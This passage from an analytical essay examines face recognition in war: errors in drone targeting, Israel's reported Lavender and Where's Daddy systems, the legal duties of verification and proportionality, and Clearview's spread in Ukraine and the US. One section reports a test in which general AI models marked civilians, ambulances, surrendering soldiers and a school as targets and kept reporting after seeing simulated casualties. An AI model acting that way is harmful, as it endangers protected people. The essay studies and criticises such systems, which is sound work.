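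Errors at the two stages add up. Suppose analysts are right about 90 per cent of the people they nominate, and 95 per cent of the face matches are correct. If the errors are independent, both steps will be right in about 86 per cent of strikes. The rest, roughly one strike in seven, will hit the wrong person, unless he happens to be a fighter anyway.

American forces tried to connect these steps in Afghanistan. A 2014 US Army handbook, which Rosenzweig and Pacholska quote, told commanders that biometrics "should be fully embedded into the targeting process". According to official US figures that Andersin cites, the military used biometrics to capture or kill 1,700 people between 2008 and 2017, and to keep 92,000 out of its facilities. The first figure does not separate those killed from those captured. Soldiers who match a person's fingerprint have him within reach and can usually arrest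 him. A drone can match a face from a distance, where nobody can make an arrest, so the same identification is more likely to end in a killing.

### Face recognition on drones

In early 2023, news outlets reported that the US Air Force had paid for face recognition on small drones. Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones* put the contract at $800,000 and reported that the software firm RealNetworks had won it two years earlier. Fudzilla's *US Air Force experimenting with facial recognition on drones* gave the sum as $729,056 and quoted the contract, which listed special operations, surveillance and "other expeditionary use-cases".

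One stated aim of the contract was to allow a "real-time autonomous response by the robot", which could mean anything from following a person to attacking one. Fudzilla observed that drones of this size do not typically carry weapons. The contract sum also seems more suited to adapting software than to equipping a force. Rosenzweig and Pacholska nevertheless cite the contract as evidence that some states already have drones with face recognition for acquiring targets, and they conclude that targeting by face is "around the corner".

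The later evidence is limited. DefenseScoop reports that US Special Operations Command has asked industry about face recognition, speaker identification and DNA profiling, and is exploring how AI could process the data its troops gather, but this enquiry may not lead to a purchase. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes a trial in which small drones took off, searched an area and sent the targets they had detected to soldiers' handheld devices without further human input. The trial demonstrated detection, which is a different task from recognising a particular face, and the Army had not yet fielded the target recognition software.

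In Gaza, Israeli intelligence used face recognition on drone footage, but the programme's documented mistakes are wrongful arrests. Rosenzweig and Pacholska wrote in January 2025 that little was known about the use of face recognition for targeting. There is still no public confirmation that any drone has attacked a person based on its own face match.

### The case for lawful use

Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that international humanitarian law is neutral about technology, so lawyers should judge a tool by its normal or expected use. They write that an imagined abuse proves little because soldiers can misuse almost any equipment. They expect armies to use face matches to supplement other intelligence, and rarely as the only basis for an attack.

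Rosenzweig and Pacholska do not think that privacy rules it out either. In their reading, IHL protects some aspects of privacy in detention and arguably under occupation, but none of its rules covers the privacy of people near an attack. Human rights law, where it applies, forbids arbitrary interference, and during fighting IHL largely determines what is arbitrary. Because IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, a scan that helps to verify one would normally be lawful. They see the main legal risk in the earlier collection and processing of the data. This concession matters because a face search cannot work without the gallery that the earlier collection produced.

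They argue that face recognition can prevent attacks on the wrong person. They say it can also save a commander from having to send agents close to a target to confirm who he is, or from mounting a larger operation that could harm bystanders.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska isolate the problem of identity by assuming that the designated person is a lawful target, that the need to stop that person is imminent, that the attack will not cause excessive harm to civilians, and that only lethal force would remove the threat. They then compare two operations. In scenario A, a drone scans an area and recognises person X, and the commander of an elite unit orders the unit to attack him. In scenario B, an armed drone is sent to kill person Y when she is alone in a secluded place. It recognises her and attacks without further human involvement.

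They see no legal difference between the two if the unit in scenario A attacks at once without corroborating the match. A human who only repeats what the software found does not make the attack any safer. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes a related criticism of AI companies, arguing that their "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons divert attention from the decision-support tools that help select, prioritise and validate targets. A rule that a human must give the order would prohibit scenario B and allow scenario A, even if the commander in scenario A checked nothing.

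### Where the assumptions fail

The four assumptions settle the questions of status, urgency and civilian harm before the drone takes off, leaving only identity, the part of the problem that face recognition can solve.

Circumstances can change between the order and the attack. Suppose the drone in scenario B correctly recognises its target and finds her alone. Killing her is still unlawful if she is holding up a white cloth or lying wounded. To avoid this, the drone would need a reliable way to detect surrender and injury, or a person would have to look at the picture before it fired.

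Someone who fights only now and then is a harder case. Rosenzweig and Pacholska accept that identity is irrelevant here because only conduct matters. If a match links a farmer to a file recording that he planted a bomb last month, soldiers who see him in his field today may wrongly conclude from his past conduct that he has the status of a fighter now. Andersin adds that deciding whether someone is taking part in the fighting requires a judgment about context and intention, which is difficult to translate into code. She cites Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who wrote that a machine would have to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

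People who have stopped fighting are also at risk. Rosenzweig and Pacholska warn that armies may blur the line between attacking people because they still pose a threat and attacking them as punishment for past acts, which IHL does not allow. A stored face makes this easier because it can still produce a match long after the reason for storing it has lapsed, just as the DNA sample that confirmed al-Baghdadi's death was still usable after 15 years. An army can fairly reply that armed groups do not announce when members leave and that a fighter may pretend to have quit. But it can still record when and why it listed each person, and check for recent evidence before an attack.

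Poor images make even the identification less reliable, as the street and laboratory tests showed. Andersin imagines a search of 200,000 people with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. She calculates that 2,000 people would be wrongly identified as targets, but the correct figure is 200, which is still a great many if each of them may be killed. Rosenzweig and Pacholska accept that a commander who doubts the target's identity may have to cancel the attack if the threat is not immediate and another chance is likely.

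The claim that face recognition spares civilians also depends on who is in the database. Rosenzweig and Pacholska quote a proposal to compare faces in a crowd with a database of "known combatants and non-combatants". Someone who is not in the database produces no match, which does not show whether he is a fighter or a civilian. They also suggest using the software to check people near a target, except where it cannot confirm who they are. In a city where the army has enrolled few residents, that exception would cover most strikes. An army could avoid it by enrolling everybody, but then protecting civilians would be a reason for more checkpoints like those in Hebron.

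Face recognition offers the clearest protection when it is used as a veto. If an army already has enough evidence to attack a named man, and adds a rule that it will not fire without a match, the rule can only reduce the number of strikes. The rule will sometimes let a real target escape, and a false match can still allow a strike on the wrong man. The benefit disappears if commanders accept weaker evidence because they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

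### Lavender and Where's Daddy

The best-known system for choosing people to attack appears to rely mainly on other kinds of data. In *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported what six Israeli intelligence officers had told him about their work in the Gaza war.

According to these officers, the army trained the Lavender program on information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics they shared and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants.

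Lavender therefore infers membership, which bears on legal status, while a face search finds people the army has already enrolled. An officer whom Abraham calls B. explained why the army needed it: "We didn't know who the junior operatives were." Lavender gave the army names that nobody had previously had reason to list.

Resembling known militants is weak evidence that someone is a militant. In a 2021 book about such a machine, the commander of Unit 8200 listed signs such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians displaced by war also move and change phones. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained the program said the training data included employees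 of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he considered civilians, so the program would have learned to look for people like them.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the program's choices by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists, and officers no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence for junior targets. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Listening for a male voice could not catch what B. said was the most common mistake, which arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

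A separate program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the lists and alerted officers when one of them entered his family home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score threshold for attacks. Whether a person was attacked therefore depended on how many other targets were available as well as on how suspicious he looked.

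#### The Israeli army's account

The Israeli army denies most of this in a June 2024 statement, updated in October 2026. IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under the procedure it describes, analysts may not rely on Lavender alone to identify a target. They must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In its reply to The Guardian, the army went further and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

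The army's denial that it uses prediction is the hardest part to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that it had used the tool in Gaza in May 2021, but he stressed that humans made the final decisions. The lecture shows, independently of the anonymous officers, that the army had a predictive tool before the war, but it does not show how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

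Both accounts of human review could be accurate, since the army describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. An official quoted in 2023 gave a figure between the two accounts, saying that work on a target had gone from hours to minutes, plus a few more minutes for human review.

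The officers also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it took place only in the first week or two, although the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks in. Others described a longer campaign. The 37,000 figure is not a death toll, and nobody has published how many of those people the army attacked.

#### What a 10 per cent error rate means

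If the reported error rate held throughout, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error would put the number anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. Lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate, because the program would then have marked people who looked less like militants.

The 10 per cent error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as a correct result. Abraham writes that they checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. If they counted police officers or ministry clerks as correct results, the share of marked people who were not lawful targets would be higher than 10 per cent. The army could settle this by publishing the instructions it gave the checkers.

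The program's 10 per cent error rate applies to the people it marked, not to all Gazans. It wrongly marked 3,700 of 2.3 million residents, or about one in 600. These false alarms were rare but still made up a tenth of the list, as can happen at a checkpoint where few travellers are wanted.

#### The role of face data

Nobody outside the army knows exactly which data Lavender uses. Andersin examines what would follow if it received face matches. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre said in 2023 that the unit could locate "dangerous" people from a list of people entered into the system. Andersin infers that the army may be using face recognition as an input. The 2021 book recommends feeding "visual information" and "photos" into a target machine, but it does not mention Lavender. The army's list of intelligence sources covers aerial imagery, intercepted communications, human informants and ground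 sensors, any of which might include faces.

The mistakes the officers describe involve phones, names and patterns of communication, which suggests that Lavender relied mostly on phone data. It may not have used face recognition at all. The army could still have used Lavender to nominate people and face recognition cameras to find them, but there is no proof that it did so.

### Verification, doubt and expected harm

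Customary law and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I both require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe this as an obligation of means, so a mistaken strike is not automatically illegal. They add that using a tool that is not reliable enough could breach a duty of care, and that a killing resulting from a false match could then be arbitrary under human rights law.

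How much verification is feasible depends largely on time. A soldier under fire may have seconds. With Where's Daddy, as the officers describe it, the army waited for a man to come home, and so chose the moment of attack. An officer who can wait until evening for a target also has time to find out whose phone he is tracking. If the 20-second reviews happened as reported, they would be hard to reconcile with the duty to verify.

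One of Abraham's sources defended the practice by saying, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." This assumes that the army had to attack everyone on the list. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. It argues, on theoretical grounds rather than from observed behaviour, that software which produces targets quickly and in bulk threatens this principle of restraint. An army that can check only 1,000 names properly can leave the other 36,000 alone, although this would leave some real fighters free to attack its soldiers.

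Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption and how far it binds states, such as Israel, that have not joined the Protocol. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander's assessment. Rosenzweig and Pacholska note that the law does not require absolute certainty, and no treaty sets a percentage.

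A known error rate of one in ten may or may not amount to doubt about each person on the list. But a commander can't rely on the absence of doubt if the check could not have raised any. For example, an officer who listens only for a male voice won't learn from that check whether the man is a nurse.

Longer reviews help, but they do not guarantee a good decision. Andersin cites research showing that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation and overlook evidence against it, especially under time pressure. She also describes a study in which doctors made wrong diagnoses after incorrect AI suggestions, and an experiment in which American cadets decided more quickly to shoot when they saw images of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. An army could reduce the tendency to follow the computer by making the analyst reach a view before seeing the score, though this would take longer.

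The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the particular strike. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, whatever his importance. B. said that the limit fell to five and later rose again. The army denies approving strikes by category and says it assesses each one individually. Abraham quotes a US general who said that in the war against Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that an attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

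A fixed limit would break the rule because the military value of a target varies. Uncertainty about the target also reduces the advantage that a commander can expect. With a limit of 15 and an error rate of 10 per cent, ten strikes could kill nine junior militants, one man who should not have been on the list and up to 150 other people. The officers also said that bombs sometimes fell when the target was not at home, because nobody had checked in real time. Those strikes brought no military advantage. A commander who knows how often this happens has to take it into account before approving another strike.

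### Models that pick out targets

General-purpose AI models can now mark what they classify as targets in a picture without identifying the people in it. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November by the American testing company Vals AI, examined how these models respond when asked to do this. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the testers gave the task to 14 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

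The testers built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They saved images from nearly 200 camera positions to imitate the view from attack and observation drones, and also used some real combat footage. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Marking a civilian is a mistake about status, but a surrendering soldier is still a combatant, so marking him is a mistake about whether he may be attacked now. Identifying him by his face would not correct that mistake.

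The models differed widely in how often they marked targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6 per cent. These figures include lawful targets such as armoured vehicles, so they measure how readily each model marked targets, not how often it was wrong to do so.

In another test, the models only had to report whether people were visible in drone images. After each positive report, they received a picture of the aftermath of a simulated strike, with dead and wounded people, and most models continued reporting. Nobody had asked them about the people's status. An army that divides targeting into small tasks can create the same gap among human staff if each person assumes that someone else has checked status.

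The third test used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. Many of the models marked the school as a target. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. This result shows how easily a system that relies on appearance and location can mistake a protected building for part of the base beside it, though the test does not show what led to the strike.

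Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models chose targets, how well they complied with the law of war or how they would perform in real military workflows. Most of the drone images were artificial, and a military developer could train a model specifically to recognise medics and surrender. The test is evidence that general models do not reliably make these distinctions on their own, but it does not give an error rate for any weapon. The results also do not apply directly to face matching, which involves no judgment about status.

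Field evidence on whether AI reduces civilian harm is also scarce. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. More strikes or looser rules could also have caused the increase, so the timing alone does not prove that the software did. Researchers could separate these causes only if the US military disclosed how many strikes used the software, what the analysts had concluded without it, and whom each strike killed.

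## Whether humanitarian uses make surveillance normal

Critics of face recognition worry about what officials will do with the software after using it to identify dead soldiers, though few object to the identification itself. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, told The New York Times in April 2022 that governments often test surveillance tools in war zones and later use them on civilians. She opposes every use of the technology, including humanitarian ones.

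### The argument in premises

Critics seldom set the argument out in full. It has four premises:

1. A humanitarian use, such as naming the dead, wins acceptance for a tool that people would otherwise resist.
2. Acceptance gives an agency access to the software, along with data, trained users and a budget.
3. Once these are in place, coercive uses such as screening travellers or hunting suspects cost little to add.
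4. Few rules stop the agency from adding them.

The conclusion is that the humanitarian benefit alone cannot justify deploying the tool.

This is much weaker than Greer's position. An official could accept all four premises and still deploy the software if she judged that the benefit outweighed the likely harm of the later uses. How much harm she should count depends on whether refusing the humanitarian use would make the coercive ones less likely. If an army would have bought the software for its checkpoints anyway, refusing to use it to identify the dead protects nobody.

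The third premise is the easiest to support. In March 2026 a US Army special forces command paid $78,750 for five one-year Clearview licences, or $15,750 each, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*. Once a licence is bought, an operator uploads a photograph in the same way whether it shows a corpse, a missing child or a protester.

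Whether the second premise holds depends on the tool. An army that enrols people at a turnstile, or takes over an aid agency's register, acquires a new gallery. Clearview had already scraped its gallery from the web before Ukrainian agencies began using it, so they mainly gained access to the gallery, practice in searching it and the habit of doing so.

Habit may play a larger role than it seems in making surveillance normal. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how ways of working with a system become fixed in procedures and training. The procedures then shape what people think a crisis permits. The review draws on theory and earlier literature, so it explains how a tool could become normal but doesn't measure how often this happens.

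### Clearview in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to Kyiv within days of the invasion. By mid-March 2022, Reuters reported, the firm was proposing security uses for its technology, including at checkpoints, as well as identifying the dead and reuniting separated refugees with their families. *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, a TIME investigation (Bergengruen, 2023), describes a training session that Ton-That led for 85 police officers later that month. Halfway through, one officer shared his screen to show that he had already identified two dead Russian soldiers.

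By early April, officials at five agencies were searching for prisoners of war and civilians travelling inside Ukraine as well as the dead, according to *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, a summary of newspaper reporting. The tally had reached six agencies and some 400 investigators in *At war with facial recognition*, The Record's interview with Ton-That, who said war crimes investigations were the use that had surprised him most.

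A year later the list was much longer. In Ukrinform's *Clearview CEO Hoan Ton-That* (2023), Ton-That said that 14 agencies were using the software and that the police had identified more than a thousand citizens who had lost their papers. The border guards said they had identified more than 10,000 people. *CEO of the American company Clearview AI* (2023), published by Ukraine's Ministry of Internal Affairs, lists captured Ukrainians, Russian servicemen, propagandists, alleged collaborators and people involved in criminal and administrative offences among them.

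| When | Agencies | Users | Searches so far | Uses on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 1 | Not known | Not known | Offered for operatives, checkpoints, the dead, refugees and false posts |
| April 2022 | 5 | 200 accounts | Over 5,000 | The dead, prisoners, travellers |
| April 2023 | 14 | Not known | Not known | Also war crimes, lost papers, abducted children, collaborators, ordinary offences |
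| November 2023 | 18 | Over 1,500 | At least 350,000 | Also drug cases and business owners who kept working with Russian firms |
| June 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Criminal investigations |

Through November 2023 the agencies averaged about 17,500 searches a month, more than three times the total for the first month. Ukrainian officials said the software had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. If that is right, about two searches in three identified a different Russian soldier or official, although the agencies also searched for drivers, children and drug dealers. Officials may well have counted the software's suggested matches as identifications.

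By then, naming the dead had become a minor part of the identification work. Ukraine's public website of Russian dead listed about 71,000 names, so even if Clearview had supplied all of them, they would make up less than a third of the claimed identifications.

Little information is available for 2026. AI Justice Atlas' *Ukraine* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice, reports that investigators were still using Clearview as of June and that Ukraine had no dedicated law on such tools, only general data protection legislation. It does not give the number of users or searches.

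### Whether the uses spread or started mixed

The first premise fits this history badly. The firm offered its tool for identifying the dead and for use at checkpoints within the same fortnight, so officials did not accept the first use before learning of the second. Early coverage did not present the offer as mainly humanitarian either. TechRound's *Ukraine offered tool to uncover Russian infiltrators* put the security use in its headline. The Ukrainians also did not need persuading, as Ton-That said they found it "inconceivable" that anyone would dislike the technology.

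For prosecutors responsible for Crimea, the humanitarian use came second. They first used Clearview to identify more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia, whom they had been unable to name for years. They then found that they could also search for Ukrainian children taken to Russia, and identified 198 of them.

Ton-That later said in the Ukrinform interview that the company had not realised its software could identify bodies until Ukraine had liberated some of its regions. But his letter of March 2022 had recommended the software for that purpose. He may have been thinking of murdered civilians rather than soldiers, or he may have misremembered. Either way, the letter is better evidence of when the company knew.

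The order in which uses were reported is also a poor guide to the order in which they began, and a use that first appears in a 2023 article may have begun in the first weeks. Early on, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, said that most of the government's uses of Clearview "would not be public", according to Biometric Update's *Miami police use Clearview’s facial recognition in shoplifting investigations*. Officials had good reason to talk about identifying dead Russians and abducted children, but little reason to talk about using the technology at roadblocks.

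Use of the technology still spread, but from the enemy to Ukrainian citizens and from the war to ordinary crime. The March letter, as reported, does not cover drug dealers or administrative offences. The head of IT at the State Bureau of Investigation, which brought the drug cases, called the tool "an integral part of our work". Fedorov has named customs and banking as areas where the firm's technology could be used next.

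Clearview's safeguards would not have prevented this. Each search requires a case number, and an administrator in each agency can run audits. These checks may catch an officer who looks up his neighbour, but they cannot stop the agency from using Clearview for drug cases, which also have case numbers. The firm can cut off an entire agency, but Ton-That said it would do so only for egregious abuse and had not yet done so.

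Tetiana Avdieieva, a human rights lawyer in Kyiv, told Bergengruen that she worried about the software being extended into peacetime systems under privacy laws that she and other critics consider outdated. She also feared that Russian forces could seize access to it. Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, expects officials to keep finding reasons to expand such tools because a threat will remain even after the invasion ends, though nobody can check this until Ukraine has had some years of peace.

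The mixture of uses weakens the claim that humanitarian uses cause coercive ones, but it does little to weaken the conclusion. An official who accepted Clearview's offer in March 2022 was getting checkpoint searches immediately, along with searches to identify the dead, and had to weigh both.

### What Clearview gained

Clearview was still giving Ukraine its software for free in November 2023, when the firm had just 35 employees. At the price American special forces pay, licences for 1,500 users would cost over $23 million a year, though a customer of that size would surely get a discount. The extra accounts cost Clearview far less than $23 million to run. Free access also removed a check, because an agency that buys a tool must normally explain what it wants the tool for, often in a public notice, but can skip this step when the tool is a gift.

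The firm did not gain much data either. Its gallery held about 40 billion images by then, so keeping a photograph from every Ukrainian search would have enlarged it by less than a thousandth of one per cent.

Clearview AI wanted a better reputation. Regulators in several European countries had found its scraping unlawful, and a legal settlement in 2022 largely barred it from selling its gallery to private companies in the United States. The company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the technology "only really is appreciated in times of crisis" and expected its record in Ukraine to win over critics. He also told Ukrinform that the firm was considering Ukraine as a test site for new products.

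Three years of favourable stories from Ukraine did not obviously increase Clearview AI's sales. Poulson found in *U.S. Army Criminal Investigation Division purchased more Clearview AI licenses* that a single $1.5 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, had supplied most of the firm's unclassified federal income under President Biden. Ton-That left under pressure in February 2025, amid financial troubles that reportedly included difficulty winning government contracts, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Controversial AI facial recognition biz gets a Pentagon champion*.

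Larger orders came under the next administration. ICE awarded the firm a $9.2 million contract in September 2025. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* found in procurement records that the contract was partly for investigating people ICE believed had assaulted its officers. In February 2026 the US border agency bought 15 licences for $225,000 under a contract that refers repeatedly to "tactical targeting", according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. The State Department has also moved to buy licences for the Colombian police. A harder line on immigration explains the two largest of these sales better than the war in Ukraine does.

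Poulson reported in *Green Berets are now using Clearview AI's facial recognition* that the special forces command had bought its first direct licence for $75,000. The March 2026 renewal could reach $339,415 if the Army takes up every option. In its justification, the Army said that without Clearview it would struggle to identify "high-value targets" accurately enough. A product that Clearview once advertised for reuniting refugees now helps special forces find people, though the records do not show what happens to them afterwards.

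Even here the link to Ukraine is weak. The Army's memorandum relied on an accuracy figure of 99.85 per cent, which appears to come from a Clearview press release about a test on police mugshots in 2021. The firm's connections in the Pentagon predate the invasion. Owen West, who joined its advisory board in August 2021, now heads the Defense Innovation Unit, which had more than $1.3 billion in 2025 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces. Responsible Statecraft describes this as an opening for Clearview but reports no purchase by the unit so far.

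### Missing people as a reason to buy

On 18 September 2026 the US Interior Department announced plans to buy six Clearview accounts, mainly for the Bureau of Indian Affairs unit that investigates missing and murdered Indigenous people. The bureau estimates that about 4,200 cases are unsolved (Will, 2026, *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*). The unit's work is easy to defend, but the contracting documents also listed suspects among the people to be found and extended the accounts' use to human trafficking and internet crimes against children.

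The bureau already had the software before the September notice. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which officials submitted for review in January, lists Clearview as operational and gives its purpose as investigating missing persons, crime victims and criminal suspects. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, noted the gap of several months between the two documents. Missing-persons cases may still have played a part in the original decision to adopt the tool.

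The assessment contains sensible safeguards. Staff must treat a match only as a lead and verify it before acting, and they upload photographs without names. It also includes a purpose limitation, but the permitted purpose is law enforcement in general, which covers ordinary criminal cases as well as searches for missing girls. Officials may share the results with other federal agencies and with tribal, state and local police. A family that gives the unit a daughter's photograph probably expects narrower limits on its use.

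Clearview uses such cases in its publicity. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026), an October press release, announced that an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force had located 34 missing children and teenagers. The total does not show how many of them were found by a face search, or how many the police would have found without one.

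Over the same period, the firm's software has also been used for very different purposes. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, a running list of news about the company, includes court records on the software's role in ICE surveillance of protests and a plan by Dallas police to extend their searches to trespassing and package theft. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, also describes an experimental version that could identify a face and then automatically research the person's background and associates. If the firm adds this feature to existing accounts, an agency that signed up to find missing people would get it too.

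### Rival explanations

American police were using Clearview before Russia invaded Ukraine. According to BuzzFeed News, more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 public agencies had used or tested it before February 2020, two years before the invasion. Some had looked for protesters, petty criminals or their own friends and relatives. Army criminal investigators made their first purchase, for $15,000, in the last months of the first Trump administration. By 2021 the US Defense Department was planning to search Clearview's gallery, and a government audit that year listed the Interior Department among past users. Later sales to these agencies are therefore weak evidence that the war in Ukraine changed anyone's mind about the technology.

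In Israel, security uses came before humanitarian ones. Soldiers in Hebron were photographing Palestinians for the Blue Wolf app by 2020, three years before the search for hostages. The Gaza programme fits the normalisation argument most closely, because Israeli officials said it moved from looking for hostages to looking for suspected members of Hamas. But the army already used face recognition at its turnstiles, so it had little need of the hostage search to make the technology acceptable.

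Ukraine, too, would probably have searched faces without Clearview's offer. Its police had a camera network called Safe City, which began with pilots in 2012 and now includes face recognition in the larger cities. In 2021 police said the cameras helped in about 30 per cent of criminal investigations. Other search tools were also available. Bellingcat investigators used a Russian app built on VKontakte photographs to identify soldiers who had mailed looted goods home, and Clearview's adviser conceded that people were already using PimEyes, a public face search engine, on pictures from the war. He argued only that Clearview's collection was more complete.

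An invaded state has a strong motive to find enemy agents, and no court or parliament was likely to stop it in March 2022. This explains the checkpoints well. But free access and 85 newly trained police officers seem to explain the tool's use for administrative offences a year later better than the emergency does.

### What would separate cause from coincidence

The best evidence on whether humanitarian uses lead to coercive ones is probably in Clearview's own records. Each search requires a case number and a type of crime, so the firm and the agencies could sort every Ukrainian search by date, agency and purpose. If humanitarian uses lead to coercive ones, agencies that began by identifying the dead should have added searches for suspects and travellers later, and faster than other agencies did. If the uses were mixed from the start, all of them should appear in the first weeks in fairly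 steady proportions. The labels will be imperfect because hurried officers enter whatever the form accepts, but checking a sample of case files would show how far to trust them.

Researchers could also compare peacetime police forces that bought the software for missing-person units with those that bought it for general crime. If both groups were running similar searches a few years later, that alone would prove little, because a force that wants the tool for everything may give the reason that is easiest to defend. Comparing districts that received a grant for the software with districts that did not would come closer to an experiment, if the grant was allocated for reasons unrelated to policing.

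The first premise needs a different test because it concerns attitudes. A pollster could tell half of a random sample about soldiers or children identified by face recognition, then ask everyone whether police should scan travellers or protesters. If the first half were more willing, the humanitarian story would have some effect on public opinion. Officials' files would be better evidence of whether they act on such a shift. For example, the Interior Department's Park Police dropped Clearview in June 2020 after a short pilot, but its Bureau of Indian Affairs had adopted it by January 2026. Internal memoranda could show whether missing-person cases persuaded anyone in between.

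That pilot also counts against the fourth premise because it shows that an agency can give the tool up. Regulators have had less success getting Clearview to change. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the company was still contesting a British fine and an order to delete data. Clearview argued that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that deletion could end its business. Responsible Statecraft reports that the company has avoided paying most of its European fines.

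Present evidence does not prove that humanitarian uses have made surveillance normal in Ukraine, and the claim is doubtful for the United States. The humanitarian cases have mostly been used to defend a tool that officials wanted for several reasons. That defence can still matter, because a programme that has helped find missing children is harder to cancel.

### The families who would go without answers

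If Ukraine had turned Clearview down, prosecutors might not have found the 198 children, and some Russian parents would still not know that their sons were dead. An official who refuses the tool to prevent possible future abuse harms identifiable people now. This is the best reply to the normalisation argument, and an appeal to slippery slopes does not answer it. But families lose only what face search adds to less intrusive methods, and that varies a great deal from one use to the next.

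Searching pictures from the web helps least in identifying citizens who have lost their papers. The state issued those papers, so if it still has its copy of the photograph, an official can ask the person's name and compare the face with it. A web search helps only in unusual cases, such as that of a missing man in Ukraine who remembered nothing about himself, or when the records have burned or are behind the front line.

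Similarly, fingerprints and relatives' DNA can identify a country's own dead without a face search. Face searches are more useful for identifying enemy dead whose government refuses to cooperate, though a small gallery of photographs volunteered by families could replace some of those searches.

The benefit for the 4,200 Indigenous cases depends on how many involve a face to search. The software could help find a living girl whose picture appears in an online advertisement. It can do little for the case of a woman who vanished in 1985 and left only bones, where dental records and DNA are more likely to help. The bureau could measure this benefit by counting the cases in which a face search produced a lead that relatives, police work and forensic tests had not.

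The abducted children are the hardest case for critics. The prosecutors recognised them in pictures that Clearview had copied from Russian social media, including family photographs. DNA and official registers were no help because Russia had the children. It is not clear that a less intrusive method would have found them, and a great deal was at stake for each child.

Even finding stolen children does not require Clearview's whole gallery. About 2 billion of its images came from Russian sites, a twentieth of the 40 billion it held in late 2023. At the false match rate in the London street test, a search of the Russian images would return about 20 wrong faces, compared with 400 for the full gallery. Children's faces change quickly, so the true figures could be much worse, but the smaller set of results would still be easier to check. A single prosecutors' office could run the search with photographs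 from the children's relatives. This would still involve scraping pictures of Russians who never agreed to it, but finding a stolen child seems to justify that.

An agency that wants the tool for humanitarian reasons should be willing to accept a version restricted to those uses. If it refuses because it could no longer search for suspects, finding missing people was not its main reason for buying the tool. The families would lose very little under the restriction, although it is hard to define in abduction cases. The Crimean prosecutors identified the adoptive parents along with the children, and border guards used the same software to name 50 people involved in taking them. A rule that allowed searches only for victims would have blocked some of that work, so the limit would have to depend on the case under investigation, not on who is in the photograph.

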